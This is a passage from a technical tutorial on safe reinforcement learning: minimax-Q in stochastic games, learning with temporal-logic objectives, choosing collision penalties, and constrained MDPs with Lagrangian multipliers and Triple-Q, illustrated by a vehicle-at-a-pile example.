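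Randomising helps only because neither player sees the other's choice. If the other machine saw the vehicle's move before choosing its own, the vehicle should wait, at a cost of 3. If the vehicle saw the other machine's move before choosing, it would wait when the machine comes and enter when the machine stays away, at a cost of at most 2. The modeller's choice of who sees what can therefore matter as much as the learning algorithm.

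Shapley's equation for simultaneous moves contains one such matrix for every state:

$$V(s)=\min_{x}\;\max_{o}\;\sum_{a}x(a)\Bigl[c(s,a,o)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,o)\,V(s')\Bigr]$$

Here *o* is the opponent's action and *x*(*a*) is the probability that the controller takes action *a*. Minimax-Q stores a Q-value for every state and pair of actions. In each update, it solves the matrix of Q-values for the next state and uses the resulting value in place of *W*(*s*′). With more actions, this requires solving a small linear program, a standard optimisation problem, at every step.

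For example, suppose two visits remain, the vehicle waits, the other machine comes, and the table already holds the four correct costs for the last visit. With no discounting, the new estimate is 2 + 2.8 = 4.8. If the old entry was 5 and the learning rate is 0.25, the entry becomes 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 4.8 = 4.95.

Littman's demonstration also uses a simple two-player game in which the best strategy is probabilistic. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he writes that the experiments showed advantages over standard Q-learning.

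### Why the optimum is not safe

If the 10 in the matrix stands for a collision, the strategy with the lowest worst-case cost still enters on one visit in ten. Suppose a crew repairs the vehicle after each collision and the mission continues for all 100 visits, with the same matrix at every visit. The mission then has a value of 280, compared with 300 for always waiting. The controller accepts a substantial risk to save those 20 units. On average, there are 2 collisions per mission if the opponent comes with probability 0.2, and 10 if it comes every time.

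The expected cost is 280 in both cases, because fewer collisions mean more time lost waiting. The minimax strategy protects the vehicle against high cost, and it treats a collision as equivalent to a certain amount of lost time. If a collision cost *C* instead of 10, the vehicle would enter with probability 1/*C*. At a cost of 1,000, it would enter on one visit in a thousand, but no finite cost would make it always wait, which is the only way to win the safety game.

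### When the other machines learn too

Several machines on a site may each run Q-learning and treat the others as part of the environment. The convergence proof by Watkins and Dayan assumes that the probabilities of the next state and the costs stay the same. When another machine learns, its behaviour changes, which changes these probabilities for the first machine. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

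If the vehicle in the matrix above has learned to wait, a second learner that gains when the vehicle loses will learn to stay away, because that costs the vehicle 3 instead of 2. The vehicle's table soon shows that entering costs only 1, so the vehicle begins to enter. The other learner responds by coming, which costs the vehicle 10, and the vehicle goes back to waiting. No pair of fixed actions ends this cycle, because one of the two learners can always improve by switching. A lower learning rate slows the cycle, but each table then averages costs from periods in which the other machine behaved differently. Independent learners may still settle in some games, but the theorem no longer guarantees it, and the strategies they settle on may be poor.

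Minimax-Q avoids this problem because its entries do not depend on how the opponent currently behaves. Each entry includes both players' actions, so the probabilities of the next state are fixed again, and the update assumes the response that is worst for the learner instead of the most recent one. The learner must observe the opponent's action to make these updates, which is easy in simulation but may be difficult on a site.

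The zero-sum assumption can also be too pessimistic. A digger and a loader share the goal of moving material, and neither benefits from a crash. Hu and Wellman's Nash-Q algorithm extends minimax-Q to players whose interests conflict only in part.

### Learning to satisfy a temporal-logic requirement

An engineer can ask for the strategy most likely to meet a requirement, instead of assigning a penalty to collisions. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal notation for requirements on whole runs. It has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", which can be combined. For example, "always eventually visit the pile, and never collide" requires visiting the pile infinitely often without ever colliding.

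Minimax-Q needs a numerical reward after every step, but an LTL requirement applies to an entire, possibly infinite run. To connect the two, software can translate the formula into an automaton, a small diagram of states that follows the run step by step and records the part of the history that matters for the requirement. The learner then plays a product game, in which each state combines a state of the original game with a state of the automaton.

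In the automata that Hahn and colleagues use, every step has a number, called a priority or colour. Under the parity condition, a run meets the requirement if the highest colour that occurs infinitely often is odd. For the pile, a completed visit has colour 1 and every other step has colour 0. After a collision, the automaton enters a state it never leaves, where every step has colour 0.

Hahn and colleagues add an accepting and a rejecting end state to turn this condition into a game that ends. With *k* colours and a small number ε, a step with colour *i* ends the game with probability ε^(*k* − *i*), in the accepting state if *i* is odd and in the rejecting state if *i* is even. Steps with higher colours are more likely to end the game, so the highest recurring colour determines the outcome of most runs. The learner receives a reward of 1 for reaching the accepting state and nothing otherwise.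 The controller tries to maximise this reward and the opponent tries to minimise it.

With two colours and ε = 0.01, each visit to the pile ends the game in acceptance with probability 0.01, and each other step ends it in rejection with probability 0.0001. If the vehicle never collides and completes a visit on every second step, the learner's value is about 0.99, close to the true probability of 1. If it completes a visit on only one step in a hundred, the value is about 0.5, even though every run meets the requirement. A smaller ε reduces this error but makes rewards rarer.

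Hahn and colleagues prove that the value approaches the true worst-case probability as ε goes to 0, and that when ε is below some threshold, the best strategies for the new game are also best for the original. They assume a finite, turn-based game with fixed but unknown probabilities, which aren't needed to build the new game. However, the threshold depends on the original game, so an engineer without a model cannot easily tell whether ε is small enough.

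The automaton must also be deterministic, meaning each step leads to exactly one next state. Some smaller automata allow several next states, and choosing among them requires guessing how the run will continue. Restricted forms of guessing are harmless against chance alone, but an opponent can wait for the guess and then make it wrong, so the automaton would reject a run that meets the requirement.

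### Faster rewards and their results

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) uses Rabin automata, which accept a run if it satisfies at least one of several pairs of conditions. Each pair lists some states that the run must visit infinitely often and others that it may visit only finitely often. The method does not guarantee an optimal strategy when the automaton has more than one pair. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, who developed this method, removed the limitation in a second one, which works for any LTL requirement and is presented in *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (2021).

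At each step with colour *i*, their basic version gives a reward of ε^(*k* − *i*) if *i* is odd and nothing if *i* is even, and multiplies all later rewards by 1 − ε^(*k* − *i*). The value equation has the same form as that of Hahn and colleagues, but the learner receives many tiny, certain rewards instead of a single large one that it almost never sees. Many colours still slow learning. With seven colours and ε = 0.01, the discount factor for colour 0 is 1 − 10⁻¹⁴, so information about later rewards spreads through the table extremely slowly.

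To speed this up, Bozkurt and colleagues add levels. The game starts at a level that uses a single colour. When a step has a colour too high for the current level, the game moves up with a small probability to a level that includes it. A colour that keeps recurring eventually triggers a move, though one that occurs only a few times seldom does. The paper proves that minimax-Q then converges to an optimal strategy if ε is small enough. A simpler approximation lets the controller pick one odd colour to concentrate on, but its value is only a lower bound on the true probability.

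The experiments use three small grids in which an adversary observes the robot's chosen move and can make it slip sideways with 20% probability. To satisfy the requirement, the robot can either stay in its workspace while repeatedly visiting a charger and an assigned region, or go to a charger and stay there. In either case it must never enter a danger zone. The automaton has four states and five colours. The table compares the methods on the best available plan in each grid, with ε = 0.01 and results averaged over ten training runs.

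| Best plan in the grid | Hahn and colleagues | Bozkurt: basic | Bozkurt: levels | Bozkurt: one colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at a charger outside the workspace | Poor | Good | Nearly as good | Nearly as good |
| Stay at a charger inside the workspace | Not converged after 10⁹ steps | Not converged before 10⁸ steps | Good | Best |
| Keep visiting both charger and region | Not converged | Slow | Best | Not converged |

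The size of ε explains the result in the second row. The relevant colour there is 1, so the older method ends a run in acceptance with a probability of only 0.01⁴, or 10⁻⁸, per step. The competing method's developers ran this comparison, but the arithmetic supports their explanation. In the third grid, the approximation fails because the adversary can push the robot into a different cell whenever it concentrates on a single colour.

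Bozkurt and colleagues also combined the version with levels with neural networks and trained a simulated robotic arm. The arm had to touch two targets repeatedly, stay within a boundary and avoid a ball that an adversary placed at one of five random positions. They report reasonable strategies after about 0.7 million steps and near-optimal ones after about 1.4 million. The test counted a 200-step episode as a success if the arm reached both targets at least five times in the second half and never hit the ball. This evidence is weaker than the grid results because the convergence theorem does not cover neural networks and the adversary chose the position that looked worst according to the learner's estimates.

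The highest worst-case probability that a strategy can achieve may still be low, so an engineer must look at the probability as well as the strategy. In one example from Bozkurt and colleagues, a robot must eventually reach a charging station and stay there, but the adversary can keep moving it away. The robot's best strategy is to take a route on which it gets stuck at the charger with probability 0.1.

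Requirements on endless runs can also hide differences in safety. If even waiting carried a small collision risk, every strategy would satisfy the pile requirement with probability 0, so learning would not favor the careful ones. A finite requirement, such as "complete 100 visits and never collide", solves this problem. But it does not account for time, so learning would not favor the faster of two equally safe strategies.

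Hahn and colleagues followed their method with Mungojerrie (2023), a tool for learning with such objectives, which *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) cites. Some of the newest work deals with calculation instead of learning. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) converts parity games into games about reaching a target, and *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) applies a standard numerical method to parity games.

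### Solving a known game without sampling

If the engineer has a complete model, a program can calculate the values directly. Value iteration starts with a provisional value for every state and repeatedly applies the value equation to all of them until the values hardly change. The result is exact up to a numerical tolerance. The calculation uses the model's probabilities, such as 0.02 for a 2% collision risk, so it does not overlook rare events that a sample might not contain. PRISM-games, an extension of the probabilistic model checker PRISM, solves stochastic games in this way.

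In *Assume-Guarantee Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games*, Wiltsche (2015) used PRISM-games 2.0 to synthesise strategies that meet their specification against every environment in the model. The four case studies were urban driving, drone flight paths, aircraft power supply and room temperature. To handle larger systems, the method builds a strategy for each component separately, under a contract about what the other components do. One contract is to keep a room at 20 °C or more as long as the windows are closed at least 30% of the time. Wiltsche notes that working with components restricts the strategies the method can find.

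Clocks are harder because they have infinitely many values. In *Verification and Control of Turn-Based Probabilistic Real-Time Games*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2019) replace them with whole-number counters and prove that this preserves both the best achievable probability of reaching a target and the best expected cost of doing so. The proof requires players who take turns, a limit on how long the game can stay in each location, and clock conditions without strict inequalities or comparisons between two clocks. They also cite earlier work showing that in timed games with simultaneous moves, the cost one player can guarantee may differ from the cost the other can enforce, in which case the game has no single value.

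One example is a sender that transmits a message through an unreliable medium. The medium acts as the opponent and picks the delay. With a short delay the message arrives with probability 0.5, and with a delay of 4 time units it always arrives. The sender gives up after 24 time units. The counters for the two clocks need at most 6 and 26 values, so each location has at most 156 combinations, which a computer handles easily. Five clocks with 26 values each would give almost 12 million combinations for each location. Learning avoids listing them all because a simulator produces only the states that the sampled runs reach.

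Exact tools can also evaluate a strategy after it has been learned. Once the controller's strategy is fixed, only the opponent still has choices, so the game becomes an MDP. In the grid experiments, Bozkurt and colleagues used PRISM to calculate how likely each learned strategy was to meet the requirement against a worst-case opponent. This calculation required the transition probabilities, which their learner did not need.

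## Charging a penalty for violations

The simplest way to make a learner avoid collisions is to penalize them. The engineer chooses a penalty *d*, adds it to the cost of every step that violates the safety requirement, and trains as before. For the pile, only the expression in round brackets changes, so `minE(used)` becomes `minE(used + 100*collided)`, where the model sets `collided` to 1 at a collision.

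Charging a penalty requires no new algorithm and no analysis of which states are safe. The simulator only has to detect violations, so the method works even if nobody can write down the simulator's probabilities. It can also compete with more elaborate methods. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) cites a benchmark of simulated robot tasks in which penalties produced strategies that satisfied the constraints and outperformed CPO, a well-known algorithm for constrained learning. The main difficulty is choosing *d*.

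### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a crew repairs the vehicle after a collision and the mission continues. Entering saves 1 time unit compared with waiting but adds an expected penalty of 0.02*d*. Later visits add the same expected time and penalties either way, so waiting is better when 0.02*d* exceeds 1, or when *d* exceeds 50.

If a collision ends the mission, the vehicle also avoids the cost of all later visits. Let *V* be the expected cost of the *n* − 1 visits that follow the present one. Waiting costs 2 + *V* and entering costs 1 + 0.02*d* + 0.98*V*, so waiting is cheaper only if

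$$d > 50 + V.$$

With *d* = 100, the vehicle should wait on the last visit, where *V* is 0, and on the visits just before it, where *V* grows by 2 with each step back from the end. With 26 visits left, *V* reaches 50 and the two actions tie, in which case the table assumes that the vehicle waits. Entering is better on all earlier visits, so the optimal strategy enters on the first 74 and collides with probability 1 − 0.98^74, or about 78%. For waiting to be best on the first visit too, *d* must exceed 248, which is 50 plus the 198 time units that 99 further waits take.

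| Penalty *d* | Visits entered if the mission continues after a collision | Visits entered if a collision ends the mission | Probability of a collision that ends the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 100 | 87% |
| 100 | 0 | 74 | 78% |
| 150 | 0 | 49 | 63% |
| 200 | 0 | 24 | 38% |
| 240 | 0 | 4 | 8% |
| 250 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The size of a penalty determines how much risk is worth taking to save time, and engineers can check this trade-off before any training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did so for published reward functions by calculating the crash rate at which driving scores the same as leaving the car parked. Of the nine functions they could evaluate, one of which came from a racing game, seven gave a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that never moves. Even the strictest of the nine would favour driving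 over parking for a strategy that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error.

### Runs that end early

The gap between 50 and 248 comes entirely from ending the run at a collision. Because a collision ends the run, the strategies in the table also follow an odd pattern. The vehicle takes risks at the start, when a crash would save it the most work, and becomes careful towards the end.

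Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) describe the same effect in *ROSARL*, using a chain of four states. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the run ends at a goal or in an unsafe state. The route to the goal passes through a state where the agent can get stuck for several steps. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is too small, the best strategy is to go straight there, because that loses less reward than being stuck.

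One remedy is to keep adding penalties after the violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as one that the system never leaves, with a fixed penalty at every later step. At the pile, the engineer could add a penalty of 2 time units for each visit that the collision prevented, on top of *d*. A crash would then save nothing, and any *d* above 50 would make waiting the best choice at every visit.

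Ending a run has the opposite effect if the learner collects rewards instead of incurring costs, because it then loses the rewards still to come. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) ends a run at the first violation to impose this loss, and notes that shorter runs and a smaller set of strategies to search also speed up learning. *CaT* (2024), which trains legged robots, calls this rule overly conservative, since a robot whose run always stops at a violation never learns to recover from one. It instead cuts off future rewards with a probability that grows with the size of the violation.

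Losing future rewards is a weak deterrent when few remain. Suppose each completed visit to the pile added 10 to the reward, each unit of time still subtracted 1, and a collision ended the mission with no penalty. The best strategy would be to wait on the first 95 visits and enter on the last 5, with a collision probability of about 10%.

### Bounds on the size

The pile calculation suggests a rule for choosing *d* in similar problems. The rule is to divide the largest saving from a risky action by the smallest risk such an action carries, then add the largest cost a violation could cut off. With a risk of 0.1% per entry, the result would be 1/0.001 + 198 = 1,198. An engineer needs to know the risk to choose *d* in advance, but the learner doesn't need to know it.

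Nangue Tasse and colleagues give a general formula for problems in which violations end the run:

$$d = (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

*R*max and *R*min are the highest and lowest rewards for a step. *D* is the longest expected run, in steps, under any strategy. *C* measures how much the choice of strategy affects the chance of a safe ending, and it is set by the two strategies whose chances differ least. The paper presents the result as the exact threshold below which the best strategy is unsafe. The pile is a counterexample, because the formula gives a penalty of more than 30,000 when 250 is enough. *C* is tiny in this case because two strategies that differ only on the first visit and enter on all the others have almost the same chance of a safe ending.

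Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite threshold always exists for deterministic systems, provided that failure, once unavoidable, occurs within some fixed time. With any penalty above the threshold, the best strategy avoids failure wherever possible and performs as well as any safe strategy can.

Their threshold grows exponentially with the delay between a fatal decision and the resulting failure, relative to how far ahead the learner looks. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 1,000 for a failure 50 steps after the decision is discounted to about 5 at the time of the decision. The pile example avoids this problem because its costs are undiscounted.

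### Rare violations and noisy Q-values

These thresholds describe the best strategy for a given penalty, but a learner has to find that strategy from samples. After 50 entries in a given state, there is a 36% chance that the learner has seen no collisions there. In that case, its table gives entering a better value than waiting, and a larger penalty would not help because the learner has never received it. The chance falls to 1% after 228 entries.

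The pile has 100 such states, one for each number of visits left, and each needs its own collisions. Even with 228 entries into every state, there is only a 37% chance that at least one collision has occurred in each of the 100.

Once collisions occur, a large penalty makes the samples vary widely. With *d* = 1,000, the penalty per entry has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 140. The average of 100 samples has a standard error of 14, and reducing that to 1 takes almost 20,000 samples. This noise can hide smaller differences, such as which of two equally risky routes is faster. Methods that train neural networks have a similar problem. *CSPO* (2026) notes that penalties often have to be large and specific to the problem, which can make the training updates more variable and the strategies too cautious.

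The learning rate matters at least as much as the penalty. In their Uppaal experiments, Jaeger and colleagues capped the visit counter at 2, so each new sample moves a Q-value halfway to the sampled value. Suppose the Q-value for entering on the last visit is close to 1 when a collision with *d* = 1,000 raises it to about 501. Each safe passage then halves its distance from 1. After nine, it is below 2, the Q-value for waiting, so entering is again the preferred action.

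The probability of nine safe passages in a row is 83%, so a learner that keeps trying both actions will probably end training with the wrong choice in this state. With a penalty of 100,000, 16 safe passages are needed to cancel the effect of a collision, and the probability of 16 in a row is still 72%. An engineer who relies on penalties therefore needs learning rates that shrink well below one half.

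If the risk is known, the engineer can replace the random penalty with its average. A penalty of 250 on 2% of entries has the same expected value as a penalty of 5 on every entry, which the learner receives the first time it enters. Collisions still end the mission at random, but the learner no longer has to experience one to find out that entering is penalized.

No penalty makes the training itself safe. In *Assured RL* (2020), a standard Q-learning agent kept bumping into walls because its random exploration could select actions whose value in the table was minus infinity. The problem persists if the finished strategy also randomises. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies strategies that earn a bonus for randomness and proves that a large enough penalty makes their risk as small as desired, but the theorem does not guarantee zero risk.

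### Penalties derived from a formal model

An engineer may be able to recognise a dangerous action without knowing exactly how likely it is to cause a crash. Qian and Mitsch (2023), in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, use a verified model to recognise such actions and calculate the penalty. Their example is a vehicle that should drive as fast as possible within posted speed limits. The model, adapted from one for train protection, combines rules for the controller with equations for the vehicle's motion. One rule requires full braking when the vehicle gets too close to where a lower speed limit begins.

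The ModelPlex method converts the model into a formula that checks whether the model allows an action. Qian and Mitsch replace the formula's yes-or-no result with a margin. For the condition "speed is at most the limit", the margin is the limit minus the speed. If two conditions must both hold, the calculation usually uses the smaller margin, and if either is enough, it uses the larger one. A negative margin means the action breaks the rules, and the learner receives it as a penalty. The calculation ignores positive margins because rewarding them could encourage the vehicle to drive needlessly slowly.

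A learner that brakes too late thus receives a penalty before the vehicle exceeds the next limit. At the pile, a similar rule could penalize every entry made while the other machine is too close to stop in time, whether or not a crash follows.

The size of the margin still has no natural relation to the other costs. The paper proposes two corrections:

- **Scaling** changes the size of a penalty but not its sign. Cubing turns a margin of −2 into −8, but it also shrinks −0.5 to −0.125. For speeding, the paper therefore uses a cube root for small violations and a cube for large ones.
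- **An offset** subtracts a fixed amount from every violation, so that even a slight one outweighs the cost of driving slowly.

The offset only has to exceed the other costs of a step. That would not be enough at the pile if a collision ended the mission, but Qian and Mitsch avoid this problem by letting runs continue after a violation.

Qian and Mitsch trained neural-network controllers on a simulated road with limits of 50, 80, 40 and 50 km/h. Training converged after about 3,000 epochs with the hand-designed reward and after 1,250 with the penalty from the model. The two setups used different learning rates, so the penalty may not be the only reason training converged sooner. The controllers trained with the model's penalty generally kept further below the limit, but some still broke it when the next limit was lower than the current one. Qian and Mitsch suggest a stronger penalty or a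 shield for these cases. The proof covers the rules in the model, but nothing forces the learned controller to follow them.

Another version of their reward uses potential-based shaping, which gives each state a score and adds the change in score to the reward at every step. These additions cancel out over a run, so the best strategy stays the same. Shaping is therefore a low-risk way to speed up learning, but it cannot make an unsafe best strategy safe.

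### What larger penalties cost

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) compared a low and a high penalty on two simulated tasks. In both tasks, the path the machine had to follow left the safe region by design. They trained ten controllers per setting and tested each on 1,000 runs.

| Task and penalty | Runs without a violation | Typical tracking error |
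|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, low | 1.8% | 0.53 m sideways |
| Lane keeping, high | 100% | 1.11 m sideways |
| Quadrotor loop, low | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Quadrotor loop, high | 99.9% | 1.14 m |

The high penalty removed almost all violations, and on both tasks it was safer than the two algorithms in the comparison that enforce an explicit limit. In lane keeping it also doubled the tracking error. Much of this caution was unnecessary, since Yun and colleagues' proposed method, which corrects unsafe actions, had no violations and an error of 0.53 m. They tested only two penalties, so one in between might have done better. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) tests penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 in experiments that also use a shield.

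Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties between 0 and 5 with tabular Q-learning. Their agent crosses a grid with a lava cell, and random moves replace a quarter of its chosen ones. Penalties near zero produced strategies that ended runs early by entering the lava, while those near 5 slowed learning. Their method, which estimates the penalty from the range of Q-values during training, balanced safety and learning speed well. Other methods that adjust the penalty automatically, such as the one in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), do so to meet a stated limit.

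A penalty can also stop the machine from working. In *RLVP* (2026), training with a penalty and no reward for completing the task reduced success to zero in every training run. Suppose that waiting at the pile carried a 0.01% risk, runs stopped after 200 time units, and the vehicle could stay parked. With *d* = 1,000, the total would be 200 for parking and about 209 for waiting at every visit, so the vehicle would never leave its parking space. The modeller therefore has to penalise unfinished visits as well.

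Even with a sensible reward, a learner that still drives badly may find that it incurs the smallest penalty by not moving, and stop improving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its full value as the driving improves.

### When a penalty is enough

A penalty works well if the engineer wants as few violations as possible, a safe strategy can complete the task, and violations are common enough in simulation for the learner to encounter them in every relevant state. A small model with a collision risk of a few percent can meet these conditions. If the real risk is one in a million, the learner needs millions of samples per state unless the engineer penalizes the dangerous action itself.

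Penalties work poorly when a requirement allows some risk. If missions continue after a collision and the site manager accepts an average of 0.5 collisions per mission, the fastest permitted strategy enters on 25 visits. No penalty makes that strategy the only optimal one. With a penalty below 50 the vehicle enters every time, above 50 it never enters, and at exactly 50 all strategies have the same expected cost. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that allow some risk.

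Several signs indicate that a penalty has failed. The engineer can look for them by recording time, violations and completed visits separately, because the total cost can hide a bad exchange between them:

- The average run gets shorter while fewer missions reach their last visit. The strategy is probably saving time by crashing.
- The vehicle takes risks early in the mission and waits near the end, although every visit is equally dangerous.
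- The vehicle rarely crashes but leaves many visits unfinished.
- The strategy enters in states where the training data contain no collisions. The table then has no evidence about the risk there.
- Training with a different random seed produces a strategy that takes risks in different places, which points to noisy Q-values.
- Doubling *d* changes the strategy. Above the threshold it should stay the same, so either the original penalty was too small or the training has not settled.

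## Setting an explicit limit on violations

Suppose the site manager accepts a 5% chance that a mission ends in a collision. With a fixed penalty, the engineer can approach that figure only by trial and error. In the pile example, a penalty of 240 gives a risk of 8%, and a penalty of 250 reduces it to zero. A constrained MDP includes the 5% limit in the problem definition, and the learning algorithm adjusts the penalty automatically.

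The standard reference is Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), now published by Routledge. For the pile, the problem is

$$\min_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad N(\pi)\le\delta$$

where π is a strategy, *J* its expected time, *N* its expected number of violations and δ the limit. If a collision ends the mission, *N* is also the probability of a collision. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, use this fact to limit the probability of reaching an error state. They charge a second, undiscounted cost of 1 when a run reaches such a state. They keep this cost apart from the ordinary reward because of cases like a chemical plant that might explode, where they think it inappropriate to express the loss of human lives as lost yield.

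### From a limit to a penalty

The Lagrangian combines the two quantities into one, using a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)+\lambda\,\bigl[N(\pi)-\delta\bigr]$$

For a fixed λ, the term −λδ is the same for every strategy, so minimising *L* means minimising *J* + λ*N*. This is an ordinary MDP problem in which each violation adds λ to the cost. The multiplier is therefore a penalty, like *d* in the previous section.

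To find the right λ, note that any strategy within the limit has *N* − δ ≤ 0, so its *L* is no greater than its *J*. The minimum of *L* is thus a lower bound on the cost of the best permitted strategy, and the most useful λ is the one that makes this bound as high as possible. The slope of the bound at λ is *N* − δ, where *N* belongs to the strategy that is best for that λ. Moving uphill gives the update

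$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\beta\,[N-\delta]\bigr)$$

with a step size β. The penalty rises while violations exceed the limit and falls while they stay below it.

The table shows the results of applying this update to the pile with δ = 0.05 and β = 100, assuming the vehicle uses the exact best strategy after every change of λ.

| Round | λ | Visits entered | Probability of a collision |
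|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 86.7% |
| 2 | 81.7 | 84 | 81.7% |
| 3 | 158.4 | 45 | 59.7% |
| 4 | 213.1 | 18 | 30.5% |
| 5 | 238.6 | 5 | 9.6% |
| 6 | 243.2 | 3 | 5.88% |
| 7 | 244.1 | 2 | 3.96% |
| 8 | 243.1 | 3 | 5.88% |

From round 6, λ moves back and forth around 244, the value at which entering and waiting on the third visit have the same weighted cost. Entering on the first two visits gives a risk of 3.96%, and also entering on the third raises it to 5.88%, above the 5% limit. A deterministic strategy enters on a fixed set of visits, and no such set gives a risk of exactly 5%. The best strategy enters on the first two visits and enters on the third with probability *p*, where 0.0396 + 0.0192*p* = 0.05. This gives *p* ≈ 0.54 and an expected time of 187.7, compared with 190.2 for two entries.

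The lower bound at λ = 244 is also 187.7, so it is exact in this example. Altman proves in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the linear programs for the strategy and for the multiplier have the same optimal value under suitable conditions.

The site manager can also use the final λ to estimate how much time a looser limit would save. Near 5%, raising the permitted risk by half a percentage point saves about 1.2 time units per mission (244 × 0.005).

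### Two tables and a multiplier

A learner does not know *N* and has to estimate it. It keeps one Q-table for time and another for violations, and repeats three steps:

1. In each state, take the action with the lowest value of *Q*time + λ*Q*violation, apart from some exploration.
2. After each step, update both tables, using the same next action for both.
3. After a batch of runs, compare the violations with δ and adjust λ.

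If each table used its own minimum in step 2, the two would describe different strategies. With two visits left, one table would show 1.98 time units, the average for entering twice, and the other would show zero risk, the result of waiting twice, but no strategy achieves both.

The batches in step 3 must be large. After 100 missions, an estimated risk of 5% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, more than the difference between two entries and three. After about 2,000 missions, the standard error falls to 0.5 points. If λ changes too quickly, it responds to noise, and the penalty changes again before the tables have adapted to it.

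Geibel and Wysotzki start with the strategy of least risk and gradually give more weight to the reward until the risk exceeds the limit. Their algorithm looks for a good deterministic strategy, which for the pile would be the one with two entries. It is a heuristic, but they applied it successfully to a simulated feed tank with random inflows, where the tank level and the concentrations had to stay within set ranges with a given probability.

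### Why the learner has to randomise

Q-learning normally ends with a greedy strategy, which always takes the action with the lowest value in the table. For the pile, this strategy makes two entries when λ is just above 244 and three when it is just below. Neither number of entries uses exactly the permitted risk, so λ never converges. Noise makes the switching between two and three entries more erratic, because a change of 1 in λ changes the difference in value between entering and waiting on the third visit by only 0.02 time units.

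The optimal strategy can still be recovered from the oscillation. Each round with three entries raises λ by 0.88, and each round with two lowers it by 1.04. For these changes to balance, the vehicle must make three entries in 54% of rounds, which is the optimal probability of the third entry. An engineer can therefore store the strategies from all rounds and pick one at random before each mission, rather than use only the last one, which could break the limit.

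The difference can be much larger than one visit. In the earlier example with repairs and a limit of 0.5 collisions per mission, the multiplier fluctuates around 50, and the greedy strategy switches between entering on every visit and never entering. On average, a quarter of the rounds have 2 collisions per mission and the rest have none.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the optimal strategy. To solve this, the paper adds λ to the state and keeps updating it while the machine operates, so the oscillation becomes part of the controller.

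Few decisions need to be random. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that *K* limits never require random choices in more than *K* states. This result applies to long-run averages in a finite MDP where every deterministic strategy eventually settles into one set of recurring states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a similar result for discounted rewards. The pile has one limit and needs one random decision, on the third visit.

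### Triple-Q and its guarantees

*A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) turned the two-table scheme into an algorithm with proved bounds. The algorithm is called Triple-Q, after its two Q-tables and a "virtual queue" that keeps a running total of excess violations. λ is the length of the queue divided by a constant.

The engineer fixes the number of training runs, *K*, in advance. Triple-Q divides them into frames of *K*^0.6 runs and changes λ only between frames. With 100,000 runs, there are 100 frames of 1,000 runs each, and the learning rate for the *t*-th visit to an entry within a frame is 11/(10 + *t*). This rate falls from 1 at the first visit to one half at the twelfth. It resets in each new frame, so estimates made under an old penalty soon lose their influence.

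The proof relies on two additions to the algorithm. The algorithm gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, which ensures exploration. It also uses a limit slightly stricter than the real one, to compensate for errors in its estimates.

The theorem covers finite tables, runs of fixed length and rewards between 0 and 1. It also requires Slater's condition, which means that some strategy must stay below the limit by a positive margin, called the slack. Always waiting at the pile carries no risk, so with a 5% limit the slack is 0.05. With a limit of zero there is no slack, so the theorem does not apply.

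Wei and colleagues bound the regret, the total reward lost during training compared with using the best permitted strategy from the start. Apart from constants and logarithms, it grows no faster than *K*^0.8. The average loss per run therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it can take 32 times as many runs. The total violation over training, measured relative to the limit, is zero or less once *K* is large enough. *Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis for MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2020) had earlier extended Q-learning with a bound on violations that was sublinear but still grew with the length of training.

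For the pile's 100 steps and slack of 0.05, the theorem's formula for "large enough" requires more than 10^70 training missions. Wei and colleagues needed far fewer in their own test, which used a small grid where the agent was allowed to hit obstacles at most six times on average. Triple-Q learned a good strategy within that limit in about 20,000 runs. The theorem describes how the errors shrink as training gets longer, but it isn't useful for planning how many missions to train for.

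Triple-Q also does not produce a single final strategy covered by the theorem. Wei and colleagues suggest drawing at random from all *K* strategies used in training. As a less demanding alternative, they stop updating the Q-tables but let the queue keep changing. This worked about as well in their grid test, but they call it a heuristic.

### Improvements since Triple-Q

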